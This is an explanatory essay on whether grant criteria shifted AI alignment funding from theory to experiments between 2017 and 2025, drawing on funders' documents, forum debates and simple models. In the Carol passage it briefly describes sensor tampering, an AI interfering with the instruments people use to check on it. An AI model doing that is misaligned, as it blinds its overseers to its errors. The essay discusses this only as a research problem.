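# Did Grant Criteria Move AI Alignment Funding from Theory to Experiments? The Evidence, 2017 to 2025

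## Theory, experiments and the funders who paid for them

AI alignment researchers try to make artificial intelligence systems do what their designers intend. Around 2017, much of their work was mathematics and conceptual argument about systems that nobody had built yet. By 2025, most of it was experiments on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The empirical turn is this rise in experiments' share of the field's people, papers and money. Some researchers blame the funders, who they say rewarded results that are easy to measure. Others point to progress in language models, theorists' loss of confidence in their own programmes, or hiring by AI companies.

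### One example of each kind

Theoretical alignment research is mathematical or conceptual work done without experiments on trained models. Until 2024, the main organization doing this work was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI started the branch of theory called agent foundations, the search for formal accounts of reasoning, decision and agency. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) is a good example.

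Their problem was how to be unsure about a mathematical fact, which ordinary probability theory doesn't allow. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, for example, then every statement implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 before doing any calculation, which no reasoner with limited time can manage.

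Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a stock market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. A slow process proves theorems while traders look for unreasonable prices and bet against them. Prices meet the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. The paper presents an algorithm that meets the criterion and proves, for example, that its probabilities become consistent in the limit and that it learns to give about 10% to "the nth digit of π is a 7" for large n, provided the digits are hard to predict. The paper uses no trained model. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", since the algorithm wastes computing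 power and its guarantees hold only in the long run.

Empirical alignment research gets its results from experiments on trained AI systems. The example here is from 2017 itself. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, needs somebody to write down the reward, and for a task like scrambling an egg nobody knows how. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, let people supply it by comparison. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network $\hat{r}$ then learned to assign rewards that would predict these choices, on the assumption that

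$$\hat{P}[\text{clip 1 preferred}] = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total rewards that $\hat{r}$ gives to the two clips. A second network learned to act so as to collect the predicted reward, and its new behaviour supplied the clips for the next comparisons.

The team tried this on Atari games and simulated robots. The system learned most of the tasks with between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, without seeing the true score. It learned a backflip from about an hour of feedback. When the team switched off its method for choosing which clips to show, performance improved on some tasks.

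Both papers have checkable results, since the first offers a proof, which is about as checkable as anything. Theory is harder to judge before there is a theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues say it was unclear what would count as a satisfactory solution in their field, so researchers listed properties that a good reasoner ought to have and looked for something that had them. A funder reading a proposal at that stage has very little to judge the work against.

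### Work that resists sorting

Theory and experiments can overlap in one person's work or in a single paper. Paul Christiano, the first author of the human feedback paper, also wrote a 2014 proposal about uncertainty in mathematics that *Logical Induction* cites. Christiano and colleagues also note that their human feedback method is a special case of a theoretical framework that treats a human and a robot as players in a game.

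The theory of neural networks is harder to classify. A theorem about what networks of a certain shape can learn is theoretical if its author never trains one. But groups such as Timaeus, which uses a branch of mathematical statistics called singular learning theory, take quantities from the mathematics and measure them in real networks. In interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network, the daily work is experimental, but researchers often hope for a general account of how networks represent things. A workable rule is to classify research by where the evidence for its results comes from. By that rule, most interpretability is empirical, and so is most of the work of a group like Timaeus, though a reader who cares more about mathematical ambition than method could fairly call that group's work theoretical.

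Evaluations test what an AI system can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. They involve experiments on trained models, so by the same rule they are empirical. It still makes sense to count them separately, because they took much of the money in 2024 and because a test of a model's abilities need not include any idea for making the model behave as intended. Counting them as empirical alignment research would overstate the shift from theory to experiments among people working on the problem theorists had set out to solve.

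When it is unclear whether a grant paid for theory or experiments, the grant records seldom contain enough detail to tell. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Timaeus, the evaluation group METR and an agent foundations network together in alphabetical order, and gives the purpose of each grant as general support, meaning money not tied to a named project or result. Anyone adding up the totals has to know what each group does and classify the grants by hand.

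### The payers

**Open Philanthropy**, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety throughout the period. Its money comes mainly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its salaried staff investigate possible grants. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), they usually find grants through their own research rather than applications. They also issue requests for proposals, which are public calls that name the research a funder wants to pay for.

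Coefficient Giving (2025) says it first picks causes by their importance, their neglectedness and the chance that money will help, then looks for the most impact per dollar within each cause. Where the final goal is too hard to measure, such as lowering the probability of catastrophe, it relies on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking. By its own account, then, the funder did not require proof of ultimate impact. But this leaves open what the intermediate goals were, and they could have favoured work with checkable output. The description also dates from the end of the period and covers every cause from malaria to AI, so it is weak evidence of how a programme officer judged a theory proposal in 2018.

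Practice in 2026 was looser still. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that a typical grant needs active sign-off from one person besides its main investigator. Twelve days after its first conversation with the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, the funder approved a first grant for the institute he founded to bring top mathematicians into AI safety. That is too little time to check a research result, so the funder was relying on its judgment of Tsimerman.

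**The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF)** made small grants, often to individuals, from 2017 until it closed in August 2026. It belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-minded giving, and raised its money from donors. Its managers worked part-time, and one of them explains in *Closing the LTFF* (2026) that the fund aimed to rely on people who spent most of their working time on the kind of work it funded. Working researchers and organizers therefore judged the applications, bringing whatever insight and bias they had from their own projects. The fund's successor, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, still focuses on early-stage projects and describes itself as tolerant of failure.

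**The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)**, founded in 2019, distributes money that comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes the fund's unusual procedure, the S-Process. A dozen outside recommenders each estimate, for every application, how much good each additional dollar would do. Tallinn specifies how much he wants to defer to each recommender. Software calculates grant amounts from both sets of judgements, and Tallinn can still adjust them. The design favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that all of them find acceptable.

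This could matter a good deal for theory, because a proposal that most evaluators find obscure can still get money if one of them believes in it. In 2025 one of the recommenders was Nate Soares of MIRI, a co-author of *Logical Induction*. Under the rules for 2026, however, the Survival and Flourishing Fund guarantees consideration only to applicants who have first won a Speculation Grant, a quick award that a single approved person can make. This requirement seems easy to meet. According to Manifund, the fund has said that over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received one.

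**Government programmes** started late and mostly work by open call. AI Forge, a joint programme of the American research agencies DARPA and NSF, invites universities to submit abstracts on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance, and awards in the current cycle last about a year. In a scheme like this, the official who drafts the call makes much of the funding decision before any researcher applies. The Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, combines public money with contributions from philanthropies and companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

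**AI companies** fund research mainly through salaries, but they also give money to outsiders. Christiano and his co-authors worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, so their project needed a manager's approval and access to the company's computers, and no grant-maker had to judge it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with several philanthropies and Tallinn, set up the AI Safety Fund for outside researchers in late 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists independent, standardized evaluations among the fund's aims, which suggests that theoretical work is a lower priority.

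### Four reasons to say no

Suppose a funder in 2017 declines a proposal to extend logical induction. The funder may think that no outsider could tell, within the life of the grant, whether the work had made progress. This is a measurability requirement, whether it is a written rule or only a habit of the staff. Or the funder may apply a relevance criterion, because it expects advanced AI to consist of large neural networks and doubts that even a successful theory of ideal reasoners would help with those. It is also possible that the mathematics is poor, that the applicant isn't able to do the work, or that the funder is worried about its own reputation.

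A funder might reject a theory project because it couldn't tell whether the project had succeeded, or because it doubted the project's relevance. Only the first reason supports the charge that a demand for measurable results pushed theory out. If the project were guaranteed to reach its stated goal, a funder worried only about telling success from failure would have no reason to decline, but one that doubted its relevance still would, because the goal itself seems useless. The two reasons are hard to separate in real correspondence, since "we do not see how this will help" can express either.

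At least one theorist has lost a grant because of his reputation, a factor that is easy to overlook. SFF recommended funding for John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, in 2025 and again in 2026. According to Manifund, the fund withdrew the second recommendation on October 3, 2026, because of public statements by Wentworth that it found objectionable. His name no longer appears on the 2026 list, so anyone who later counts theory grants from that list will find one fewer and won't see why.

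The same pressure can act before anyone applies. *Closing the LTFF* says that grants to individuals, to for-profit companies and to work close to policy often brought legal or reputational risk for the parent charity, and that the manager who wrote it over time adjusted which grants he would consider to fit the charity's operational limits. Theorists outside universities often need individual grants, so a rule about a recipient's legal form could have reduced funding for theory even if nobody had a view on theory. How often this happened is unknown.

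A proposal can also survive all four objections and still be rejected. Funders decline proposals whose expected value per dollar falls below a threshold, called the funding bar, and Coefficient Giving says it expects to keep turning down good proposals to save room for its most important bets. When the bar rises, a funder first drops the proposals with the weakest case on whatever it cares about, so a funder that only mildly prefers checkable results can end up rejecting proposals as if it required them.

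### Three things "shift" can mean

The claim that funding shifted from theory to experiments may mean that theory received fewer dollars, that it received a smaller share of the dollars, or that a smaller share of researchers worked on it. One of these can be true while another is false. Suppose a field's total funding grows from $10 million to $100 million, while its funding for theory grows from $5 million to $10 million. Theory's funding has doubled, but its share has fallen from a half to a tenth.

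Theory's share of funding can fall while the mix of researchers stays the same, because experiments need computers. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to plan for larger compute budgets, which theorists have little use for. The mix of researchers can also change without any grants, when a company hires people whom no philanthropist was funding.

The causal question is whether theory would have kept its place in the field if funders had judged it differently. Answering it means comparing what happened with a history in which the language models, the theorists' doubts and the job offers were the same, but funders did not ask for checkable results. The answer may depend on whether "place" means the number of theorists employed or theory's share of the field. More patient funders could certainly have kept more theorists on salary, but it is much less clear that they could have preserved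 theory's share while companies were hiring for experiments.

Funders also saw language models improve, which makes the effect of their grant criteria harder to isolate. If a programme officer stopped funding agent foundations because language models had made it look irrelevant, the funder's decision moved the money, but the progress of the models explains that decision, and dropping a measurability requirement would have changed nothing. The most useful evidence comes from funders who faced the same field under different rules. At a fund like SFF, one enthusiast can get a proposal funded, and the money comes as general support. If a demand for measurable results was the main cause of the shift, such a fund should have kept paying for theory after Open Philanthropy lost interest, as long as there were still theorists who wanted the money.

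## The case that demands for measurable results pushed theory out

A theorist can work for years before having anything to show, while a grant to an individual may last only six months. If a funder renews grants based on visible results, theorists will lose their funding sooner than experimenters, even if the funder thinks highly of theory. The funder can be right each time it judges that a theorist has made no progress so far, and the field can still lose the few who would eventually have succeeded.

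John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) describes how demands for measurable results might push theory out. Wentworth, an agent foundations researcher, posted it as a postmortem on LessWrong, a public forum used by alignment researchers. He compares the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is there. He thinks most alignment researchers likewise choose problems because they are easy, whether or not humanity's survival depends on solving them. He assumes this is true and tries to explain how it came about.

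### Alice and Bob

Two hypothetical researchers, Alice and Bob, have just finished computer science degrees and each joined a training programme or won a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. Bob works on debate, a proposal to have two AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can find the truth more easily. After a few months, Alice understands much better why her problem is hard and correctly concludes that she has no way to approach it. Bob has produced something small but tangible and feels that he is making progress.

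Alice now moves to another topic, burns out, or loses her grant because "funders correctly see that she has no outputs". Bob keeps working and keeps his funding. It is very hard to measure how much his work lowers the risk from AI, but anyone can see that he is getting something done, and the process rewards visible progress. If this happens across a whole field, most of the people left will be working on problems like Bob's. Wentworth grants that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. But the selection would work the same way even if they weren't, so a topic's popularity would be poor evidence of its value.

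Wentworth's Alice and Bob differ in whether they work on hard or easy problems, which is not quite the difference between a theorist and an experimenter. He says that theorists are not the only people who make progress on hard problems, and in the discussion under the post he treated interpretability much more favorably than other experimental work. His model would explain the shift to experiments only if most of the problems that a capable person can work on for a year with nothing to show are theoretical. That seems about right for agent foundations, where researchers first had to work out what would count as a solution, but less obviously right for the mathematics of neural networks, where a theorist may be able to prove smaller results along the way.

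One commenter rejected the example itself, arguing that the theoretical objections to eliciting latent knowledge and to debate concern the worst case and don't rule out a combination of imperfect methods that works well enough. If so, Alice gave up at the first obstacle, and Bob's small result might lead to further progress.

### Easy problems and tractable ones

A later reviewer of the postmortem gave it a negative score and argued that much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is "correct prioritization by tractability". The value of working on a problem depends on how much a solution would matter and how likely the work is to bring one closer. Suppose Alice's problem matters ten times as much as Bob's, but she has a 1% chance of progress and he has a 30% chance. Bob's work is then worth three times as much as hers. A funder that cared only about reducing risk would fund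 Bob, and from outside its choice would look the same as that of a funder that required measurable results.

Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on anything likely to be a bottleneck. If that is true, Bob will probably succeed at his work but achieve nothing useful. So the disagreement is mostly about whether work on easier problems leads towards the hard ones.

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, thought that work that seems to make no progress can often turn out to be useful. He pointed to the history of AI, where many specialists in language and vision dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching that made no progress on real understanding. Neural networks turned out to be a big step forward, but when GPT-2, an early language model, appeared in 2019, it was unclear whether its made-up news stories were a step towards general intelligence or an amusement. Wentworth accepted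 part of this, but replied that one can often see that a piece of work is too narrow to survive changes to the rest of the solution. Gao also said that most work in most fields is bad and that a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth answered that in alignment the bad work is also the work that spreads.

Gao's example also supports the theorists' case. He recalled that the paper on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably with size, went almost unnoticed when it came out. A funder who judged that line of research by its early reception would have overlooked its importance.

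Several people who want more theory still thought Wentworth had gone too far. One of the organizers of ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth praises, called the blanket dismissals silly and passed on a colleague's defence of mainstream work, which was that turning an idea into an experiment or a model is one of the main ways researchers find out they are fooling themselves. On this view, demanding tangible results is good for the research as well as convenient for the funder. The argument is strongest for conceptual work, where a long chain of plausible steps can go wrong without anybody noticing. A proof can be checked directly, although checking it doesn't establish whether the theorem is relevant to real AI systems.

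Theorists also disagree about which problems are the hard ones. Another critic noted that Paul Christiano had published a list of 27 disagreements with MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, and concluded that most people's views of the problem must be wrong. This critic guessed that sticking with a doomed approach had done as much damage as choosing easy topics. A funder that stopped asking for results would need some other way to tell a theorist who is making slow progress from one who is stuck. Defenders of patience like to cite Einstein, who took about ten years to get from his first inkling of relativity to a theory. Halfway through, a funder would have had to distinguish him from everyone else who had spent five years thinking and had no theory.

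### Causes other than money

Funders have a small part in the postmortem. Alice stops mainly because she sees she is stuck, and the funder who ends her funding appears only in a parenthesis. Wentworth then adds a third researcher, Carol, whose story includes no funder.

Carol also starts on eliciting latent knowledge and notices the problem of sensor tampering: an AI system might interfere with the instruments people use to check on it, so that a problem never shows up in the data. Trial and error then stops working, because nobody can see the errors. Carol wonders whether she could do without accurate sensors, finds no starting point within a few seconds, and turns back to something easier. She then justifies the switch, perhaps by telling herself that the easier version is still useful, or that it will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the rest. Wentworth calls this flinching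 away, and he thinks arguing someone out of one justification only leads them to find another.

One commenter doubted that this happens, because people in the field win approval by pointing out new difficulties such as sensor tampering. Another insisted that it does. According to the second commenter, researchers five years earlier would say more or less openly that the real problems were too hard and that they had to eat, so they would look for funding for something vaguely related to AI safety. Both may be right, since researchers can earn respect for finding a new difficulty without getting funding for the years it would take to solve. But researchers who change topic to earn a living are responding to money, so funders share the blame.

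Wentworth calls selection the first and largest part of the explanation, but when he describes how the field reached this state, he says the main problem is recruitment. He believes many newcomers come from university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He describes them as ordinary science undergraduates from ordinary universities who lack the technical background to see how to approach the hard problems. He thinks that takes roughly the background of a physicist a few years past a doctorate.

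The reviewer who gave the post a negative score said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of researchers at MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with established mentors. Figures in the discussion support the reviewer. Only about 20% of participants in the previous four rounds were undergraduates, and about half of those accepted were working professionals. Student groups were the sixth largest source of applicants, behind sources including personal recommendations and posts on X. MATS is only one programme, and some people who applied after taking an online course may have heard of the course at a student club. But MATS is one of the two programmes Wentworth names as the starting point for Alice and Bob.

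Wentworth also thinks that company leaders favour whichever theory of safety lets them keep racing. Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) gives a much longer history of this subject. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with a physicist's skills and giving them their own community, largely separate from the existing field. He proposes no change to the rules for grants. In another exchange, he wrote that the field's present funding creates flawed incentives, but far better ones than government money would. He therefore stops short of blaming the empirical turn mainly on funders' criteria.

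### Rejection, non-renewal and anticipation

Funders could have reduced theory work by rejecting new proposals, by declining to renew old grants, or by prompting researchers to choose other topics before they applied.

A theorist applying for a first grant often has only an idea and a reputation to offer, while an experimenter can promise a dataset or a working demonstration by a certain date, so a funder that requires measurable results will prefer the experimenter. One researcher who left alignment complained that funders had advertised a desperate need for talent but then wanted "tangible results in a few narrow domains" and wouldn't fund interpretability. Ryan Kidd, in *Why I funded PIBBSS*, also saw large funders moving away from both agent foundations and interpretability. A preference for measurable results doesn't easily explain why funders would move away from both, since interpretability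 is mostly experimental.

Applicants turned down by one funder may have had few others to try. A commenter on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* wrote that most people's funding came directly or indirectly from Open Philanthropy, which also appeared to be short of capacity to evaluate grants. If so, the way one funder judged grants affected most of the field. Evaluators with little time also have a good reason to rely on whatever is quickest to check, even if no written rule requires it.

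If Alice's funder loses patience, it won't renew her grant. By then she has a record, and a year without results can look worse than no record at all. The risk is greatest for people on small grants, who have to reapply often. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, reporting on the Long-Term Future Fund's grants up to April 2023, counted 327 grants paid out, worth $12.16 million. That is an average of about $37,000, or perhaps half a year's support for one person. Some of the grants had nothing to do with AI, and their sizes varied a lot, but a theorist who lived on grants of about $37,000 would have faced a new funding decision every few months.

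Researchers can also choose topics to suit what they guess a funder wants. One wrote in the discussion that short grants had kept them producing papers for longer than was sensible, because such grants make visible progress important. A fierce critic of MATS predicted that a physicist who joined the programme would be busy writing an application to the Long-Term Future Fund and wondering which organization to apply to and which fashionable topic to take up, instead of starting to think about the problem from scratch. Stronger evidence comes from a defender of MATS, who disagreed about the programme's value but conceded that participants shouldn't feel pushed into competitive grant applications so early, and wanted some of them to have a year or two of unconditional money.

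Grant records can't show whether researchers decided against writing theory proposals because they thought funders wanted experiments. Researchers may also be wrong about what funders want. If everybody thinks a fund's staff want experiments, the fund will receive proposals for experiments even if the staff would gladly have paid for theory.

### Three rounds of renewal

A small difference in renewal rates can have a large effect over repeated grant rounds. In an invented example, a field begins with 100 theorists and 100 experimenters, all living on grants. In each round, funders renew grants for 50% of the theorists and 80% of the experimenters, and nobody new arrives.

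| | Theorists | Experimenters | Theory's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| After one round | 50 | 80 | 38% |
| After two rounds | 25 | 64 | 28% |
| After three rounds | 12.5 | 51.2 | 20% |

Theory has gone from half of the field to a fifth of it, and nobody has changed their mind about anything. Since experimenters are 1.6 times as likely as theorists to survive each round, theory's share after $n$ rounds is

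$$s_n = \frac{1}{1 + 1.6^n}$$

Theory's final share depends on the ratio between the two renewal rates and on the number of reviews. A funder that renewed 25% of theorists and 40% of experimenters would leave a much smaller field with the same mix, because the ratio is the same. If the funder kept the same rates but made grants three times as long, so that it reviewed everyone once instead of three times, theory would still have 38% of the field at the end. This is the best argument for long grants to come out of the model.

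Bergal and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund accepted 37.4% of all applications, or 50.0% excluding the roughly one in four it rejected without a full evaluation. These rates, which cover all kinds of applicants together, show that researchers who depended on the fund ran a serious risk of refusal. But if theorists and experimenters ran the same risk, it would not have changed theory's share.

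The example also leaves out newcomers. Suppose equal numbers of new theorists and new experimenters arrive in every round. Theory's share then stops falling at about 29%, where arrivals on each side balance losses. Suppose instead that newcomers only fill vacancies and copy the existing mix, perhaps because they learn from the people already there. Theory's share then falls to about 28% after three rounds and keeps falling. Most people in a fast-growing field are recent arrivals, so newcomers' choices can matter more than what happens to the original theorists. Recruitment and anticipation are therefore more important than the story of Alice suggests.

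A bigger difficulty for the charge is that the same table could describe a field in which no funder ever refused anyone. Suppose that funders renew everybody who asks. In each round, half of the theorists decide that their approach isn't working and leave, while a fifth of the experimenters leave for other reasons. After three rounds there are again 12.5 theorists and 51.2 experimenters. In general, the proportion of researchers who stay is

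$$r = w \times f$$

where $w$ is the proportion who want to continue and $f$ is the proportion of those whom funders renew. A rate of 50% can mean that everyone wanted to stay and funders refused half, or that half wanted to stay and funders refused nobody. Headcounts give only $r$, so a fall in the number of theorists can't prove that funders pushed them out. Alice's decision to change topic lowers $w$, which puts the central case of Wentworth's model closer to a theorist's loss of confidence than to a funder's refusal.

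Counting applications and refusals would only roughly separate $w$ from $f$, because people who expect a refusal may not apply and would then be counted as not wanting to continue. Funders can also refuse theorists for reasons unrelated to measurable results. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky invites others to refute his belief that the funding was controlled by mistaken views about when advanced AI would arrive and how likely it was to end in disaster. If he is right, funders did a great deal of harm by acting on those views, rather than by demanding measurable results.

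### What the charge predicts

If a measurability requirement drove theorists out, funders who rejected them should have cited missing results. A rejection letter that gives this reason is only moderate evidence, because a funder who thinks the whole approach irrelevant may find it kinder to cite a lack of results. Theorists who did have results are a better test. *Logical Induction*, for instance, presented an algorithm and proofs. A funder whose only worry was whether anyone could check the work should have been glad to pay for more after that. If it refused, or gave less than the theorists asked for, it must have had some other objection.

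For the charge to hold, there must also be theorists who wanted to continue, applied for funding and were refused. One commenter on the postmortem seems close to this description. They had worked on the hard version of the problem for months at a time, isolated and unfunded, had burned out each time, and felt that funders had failed them. Counting this case as evidence would require knowing whether they applied, to whom, and what the funder decided. Theorists who stopped because they no longer believed in their work count against the charge, as do those who gave up a secure grant for a job at an AI company.

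If the charge is right, theory should also have received a larger share of AI safety spending from funders with looser rules than from stricter funders in the same years. A positive result would be easy to overrate, because a fund that likes to fill gaps will pay for more theory as soon as the largest funder pays for less, whatever the largest funder's reasons. The money would show that theorists were still applying and that somebody thought them worth supporting. If funds that never asked for checkable results moved towards experiments at about the same time as everyone else, that would count against the charge more strongly than a positive result would count for it.

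## The case that language models made experiments the better choice

In 2016, alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI system on which to test their ideas. The best systems each did one narrow task, such as beating a champion at Go or labeling photographs. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could attempt almost any task described in words, and ChatGPT brought a similar model to the public in 2022. If researchers turned to experiments because they finally had systems worth experimenting on, most would have done so even if funders had never asked for measurable results.

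### Christiano's argument for studying known methods

Paul Christiano made the main argument in November 2016, years before GPT-3. He asked researchers to take seriously the possibility that somebody would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do whatever people can, with methods much like existing ones and without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He called this prosaic AGI and gave it a probability of more than 10%. Its developers would most likely use reinforcement learning, which can train a system to pursue anything easy to calculate, such as a company's profits. Nobody had a comparable way to train a system to do what people want.

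Christiano argued that waiting until somebody knows the design has a limited benefit. Suppose the right approach depends on some unknown detail, and the most likely possibility has probability $p$. A researcher who works on that possibility today has probability $p$ of working on the right one, so knowing the answer in advance would make the work at most $1/p$ times as valuable. If $p$ is 25%, it would be at most four times as valuable.

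Christiano also expected an eventual AGI to share techniques with existing systems. Some MIRI researchers thought nobody could align a prosaic AGI without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano answered that it is very hard to show that no method can work, and that solid evidence of impossibility would still be valuable because it might persuade developers to take another route.

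Ngo's history, *What just happened?*, describes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016, lead author Dario Amodei) as an early step towards a more empirical field. But it credits Christiano's writings with the main arguments that changed the alignment community's outlook.

Christiano's argument is about which systems to study, though, not whether to study them by experiment. In 2016 he thought the existing proposals still needed good ideas before anyone would know what experiments to run. He wrote that having the AI available might make researchers several times as efficient, but wouldn't supply the missing ideas.

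Christiano's own career followed the same pattern. He ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to Filan's (2021) introduction to an interview with him. In *AMA*, an online question session in spring 2021, he said he had left largely to work on more conceptual and theoretical questions. He moved next to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theory group. One of the people with the best access to GPT-3 had gone back to theory within a year of its release. The prosaic argument gave researchers a reason to leave agent foundations, but they could have moved to the theory of neural networks, so the argument doesn't by itself explain why so many of them moved to experiments.

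### What GPT-3 made possible

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, described the new opportunity in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), using medical advice as her main example. GPT-3 was trained on so much text about illness that it could probably have given better advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it imitated a random internet user. Cotra saw the gap between what the model could do and what anyone could get it to do as a small version of the long-term problem of getting good work out of systems with more knowledge than their supervisors.

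She proposed an experiment called sandwiching, which places a model between experts who know more than it does and amateurs who know less. Researchers look for ways to help the amateurs train the model as well as the experts would have, without using any data from the experts. The experts then judge the result. If the same methods work in many fields, they may keep working when a model knows more than any expert.

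According to Cotra, before about 2019 researchers had no access to models that could beat people at loosely defined tasks of this kind, and most alignment research agendas were older than that. The closest precedent was a 2020 OpenAI project, led by Christiano, that used human feedback to train models to summarize Reddit posts. Nobody could have run a sandwiching experiment in 2016, even with a grant, so funders' criteria can't be the reason nobody did.

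One commenter doubted that sandwiching would teach anyone much, because a business owner who hires a lawyer to draft a contract is already in the amateur's position, and centuries of practice have not produced a good solution.

### How much an experiment can tell

Researchers could always run experiments on small systems in toy worlds. Better models made new experiments possible, and these were more informative than the old ones because a result about GPT-3 is more likely than a result about a simulated robot to apply to GPT-3's successors.

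In a 2022 forum discussion, Cotra wrote that the great majority of the technical work still needed to prevent an AI takeover was empirical, measured by either hours of work or share of the credit. She was sceptical of most theory, and valued logical inductors, for example, much less than the early arguments that had drawn attention to the problem. The proofs in *Logical Induction* can be checked, so she was applying a relevance criterion.

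Another participant disagreed strongly, arguing that five years of experiments had mostly made AI more capable and, apart from work on transparency, had achieved roughly nothing for alignment. Cotra conceded part of this, saying there was much less good experimental work than there could be, partly because many of the people doing it didn't share her view of the problem.

The theoretical work that most excited Cotra was ARC's, and she disclosed that its founder, Christiano, was her husband. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* also reports that Christiano is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, a publication about AI. Cotra's and Christiano's views shouldn't count as independent evidence. Cotra's view also became a funder's view, since she led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grantmaking in 2024,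 as the podcast host Rob Wiblin notes in an interview with her.

Cotra had other reasons besides relevance for preferring experiments. In 2021 she described conceptual research as often foggy and dependent on a taste that is hard to define, whereas a good software engineer could retrain in 6 to 12 months and do useful experimental work with reasonably good feedback. She expected experimental work to grow with the AI industry, perhaps staying at 1% or 5% of its activity. She also saw impressive demonstrations as a benefit, though not a sufficient one.

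Some of Cotra's reasoning is close to what theorists complain about, but anyone who wants thousands of people in the field has reason to prefer work that thousands can learn. Cotra's reasons mostly weren't about measurability, but they may have affected theory in much the same way as a measurability requirement would.

### Less time for slow work

Better models also led many researchers to expect advanced AI sooner, which lowers the value of any programme that takes a long time. Suppose that advanced AI has the same chance of arriving in every year, and that there is a 50% chance of its arriving within $M$ years. A programme that needs $T$ years then finishes first with probability

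$$P = 2^{-T/M}$$

The table applies this to a theory programme that takes ten years and an experiment that takes one. The numbers are invented.

| Even chance of advanced AI within | Theory finishes first | Experiment finishes first |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 71% | 97% |
| 5 years | 25% | 87% |

With 20 years to go, the theory programme is the better choice if its success would be worth at least 1.4 times as much as the experiment's. With five years to go, its success would have to be worth at least 3.5 times as much. The shorter timeline alone raises this threshold, without any new evidence against the theory or any request for measurable results.

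A funder who expects short timelines will turn down long theory projects, and to the applicant the refusal will look like impatience for results. The two motives would be easier to tell apart in a project that a theorist could finish in a year but that outsiders would struggle to judge, because a measurability requirement is a reason to reject it and short timelines are not.

Short timelines can even discourage tangible output. Jacob Hilton, who runs ARC, told Transformer that somebody who expects AGI to take off within two years might feel there is no time to write. Christiano's 2016 essay had also argued that alignment work mattered more if AI came soon, perhaps ten times more if it arrived within 15 years. He used this as a reason to study existing methods, and then spent much of his career on their theory. People who expect AI soon can still work on theory, provided it doesn't need decades.

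### Which turned first, the research or the grants?

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) selects four papers, each with more than 1,000 citations, as highly influential in defining technical alignment. The oldest is the 2017 paper on human feedback. Askell and colleagues (2021) used a general language assistant to study alignment, Bai and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to be helpful and harmless, and Ouyang and colleagues (2022) trained language models to follow instructions. These three came after GPT-3, and AI companies produced all four.

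| Year | Models and research | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | *Concrete Problems*; Christiano's prosaic argument | |
| 2017 | Human feedback for games and simulated robots | Open Philanthropy gives OpenAI $30 million |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | |
| 2020 | GPT-3; OpenAI's summarization project | |
| 2021 | Cotra's proposal; Askell and colleagues; Anthropic, Redwood Research and ARC start work | Open Philanthropy first funds Redwood, which experiments on language models |
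| 2022 | Bai and colleagues; Ouyang and colleagues; ChatGPT | |
| 2023 | GPT-4; Apollo Research, which tests models, starts work | |
| 2024 | MIRI turns from research to policy and public communication | Evaluations take much of the money |

Experiments on language models began before Open Philanthropy sought to fund them. In March 2021, after the summarization project, Cotra wrote that Open Philanthropy was "very uncertain whether to prioritize this" and was not seeking applications. When a reader objected that such work was already standard, she replied that people worried about long-term risk had spent far more time and money on conceptual work, experiments in simple games and grid worlds, and mainstream work on making machine learning safer. Her statements suggest that Open Philanthropy had not been pushing the field towards language models, since it would have known if it had.

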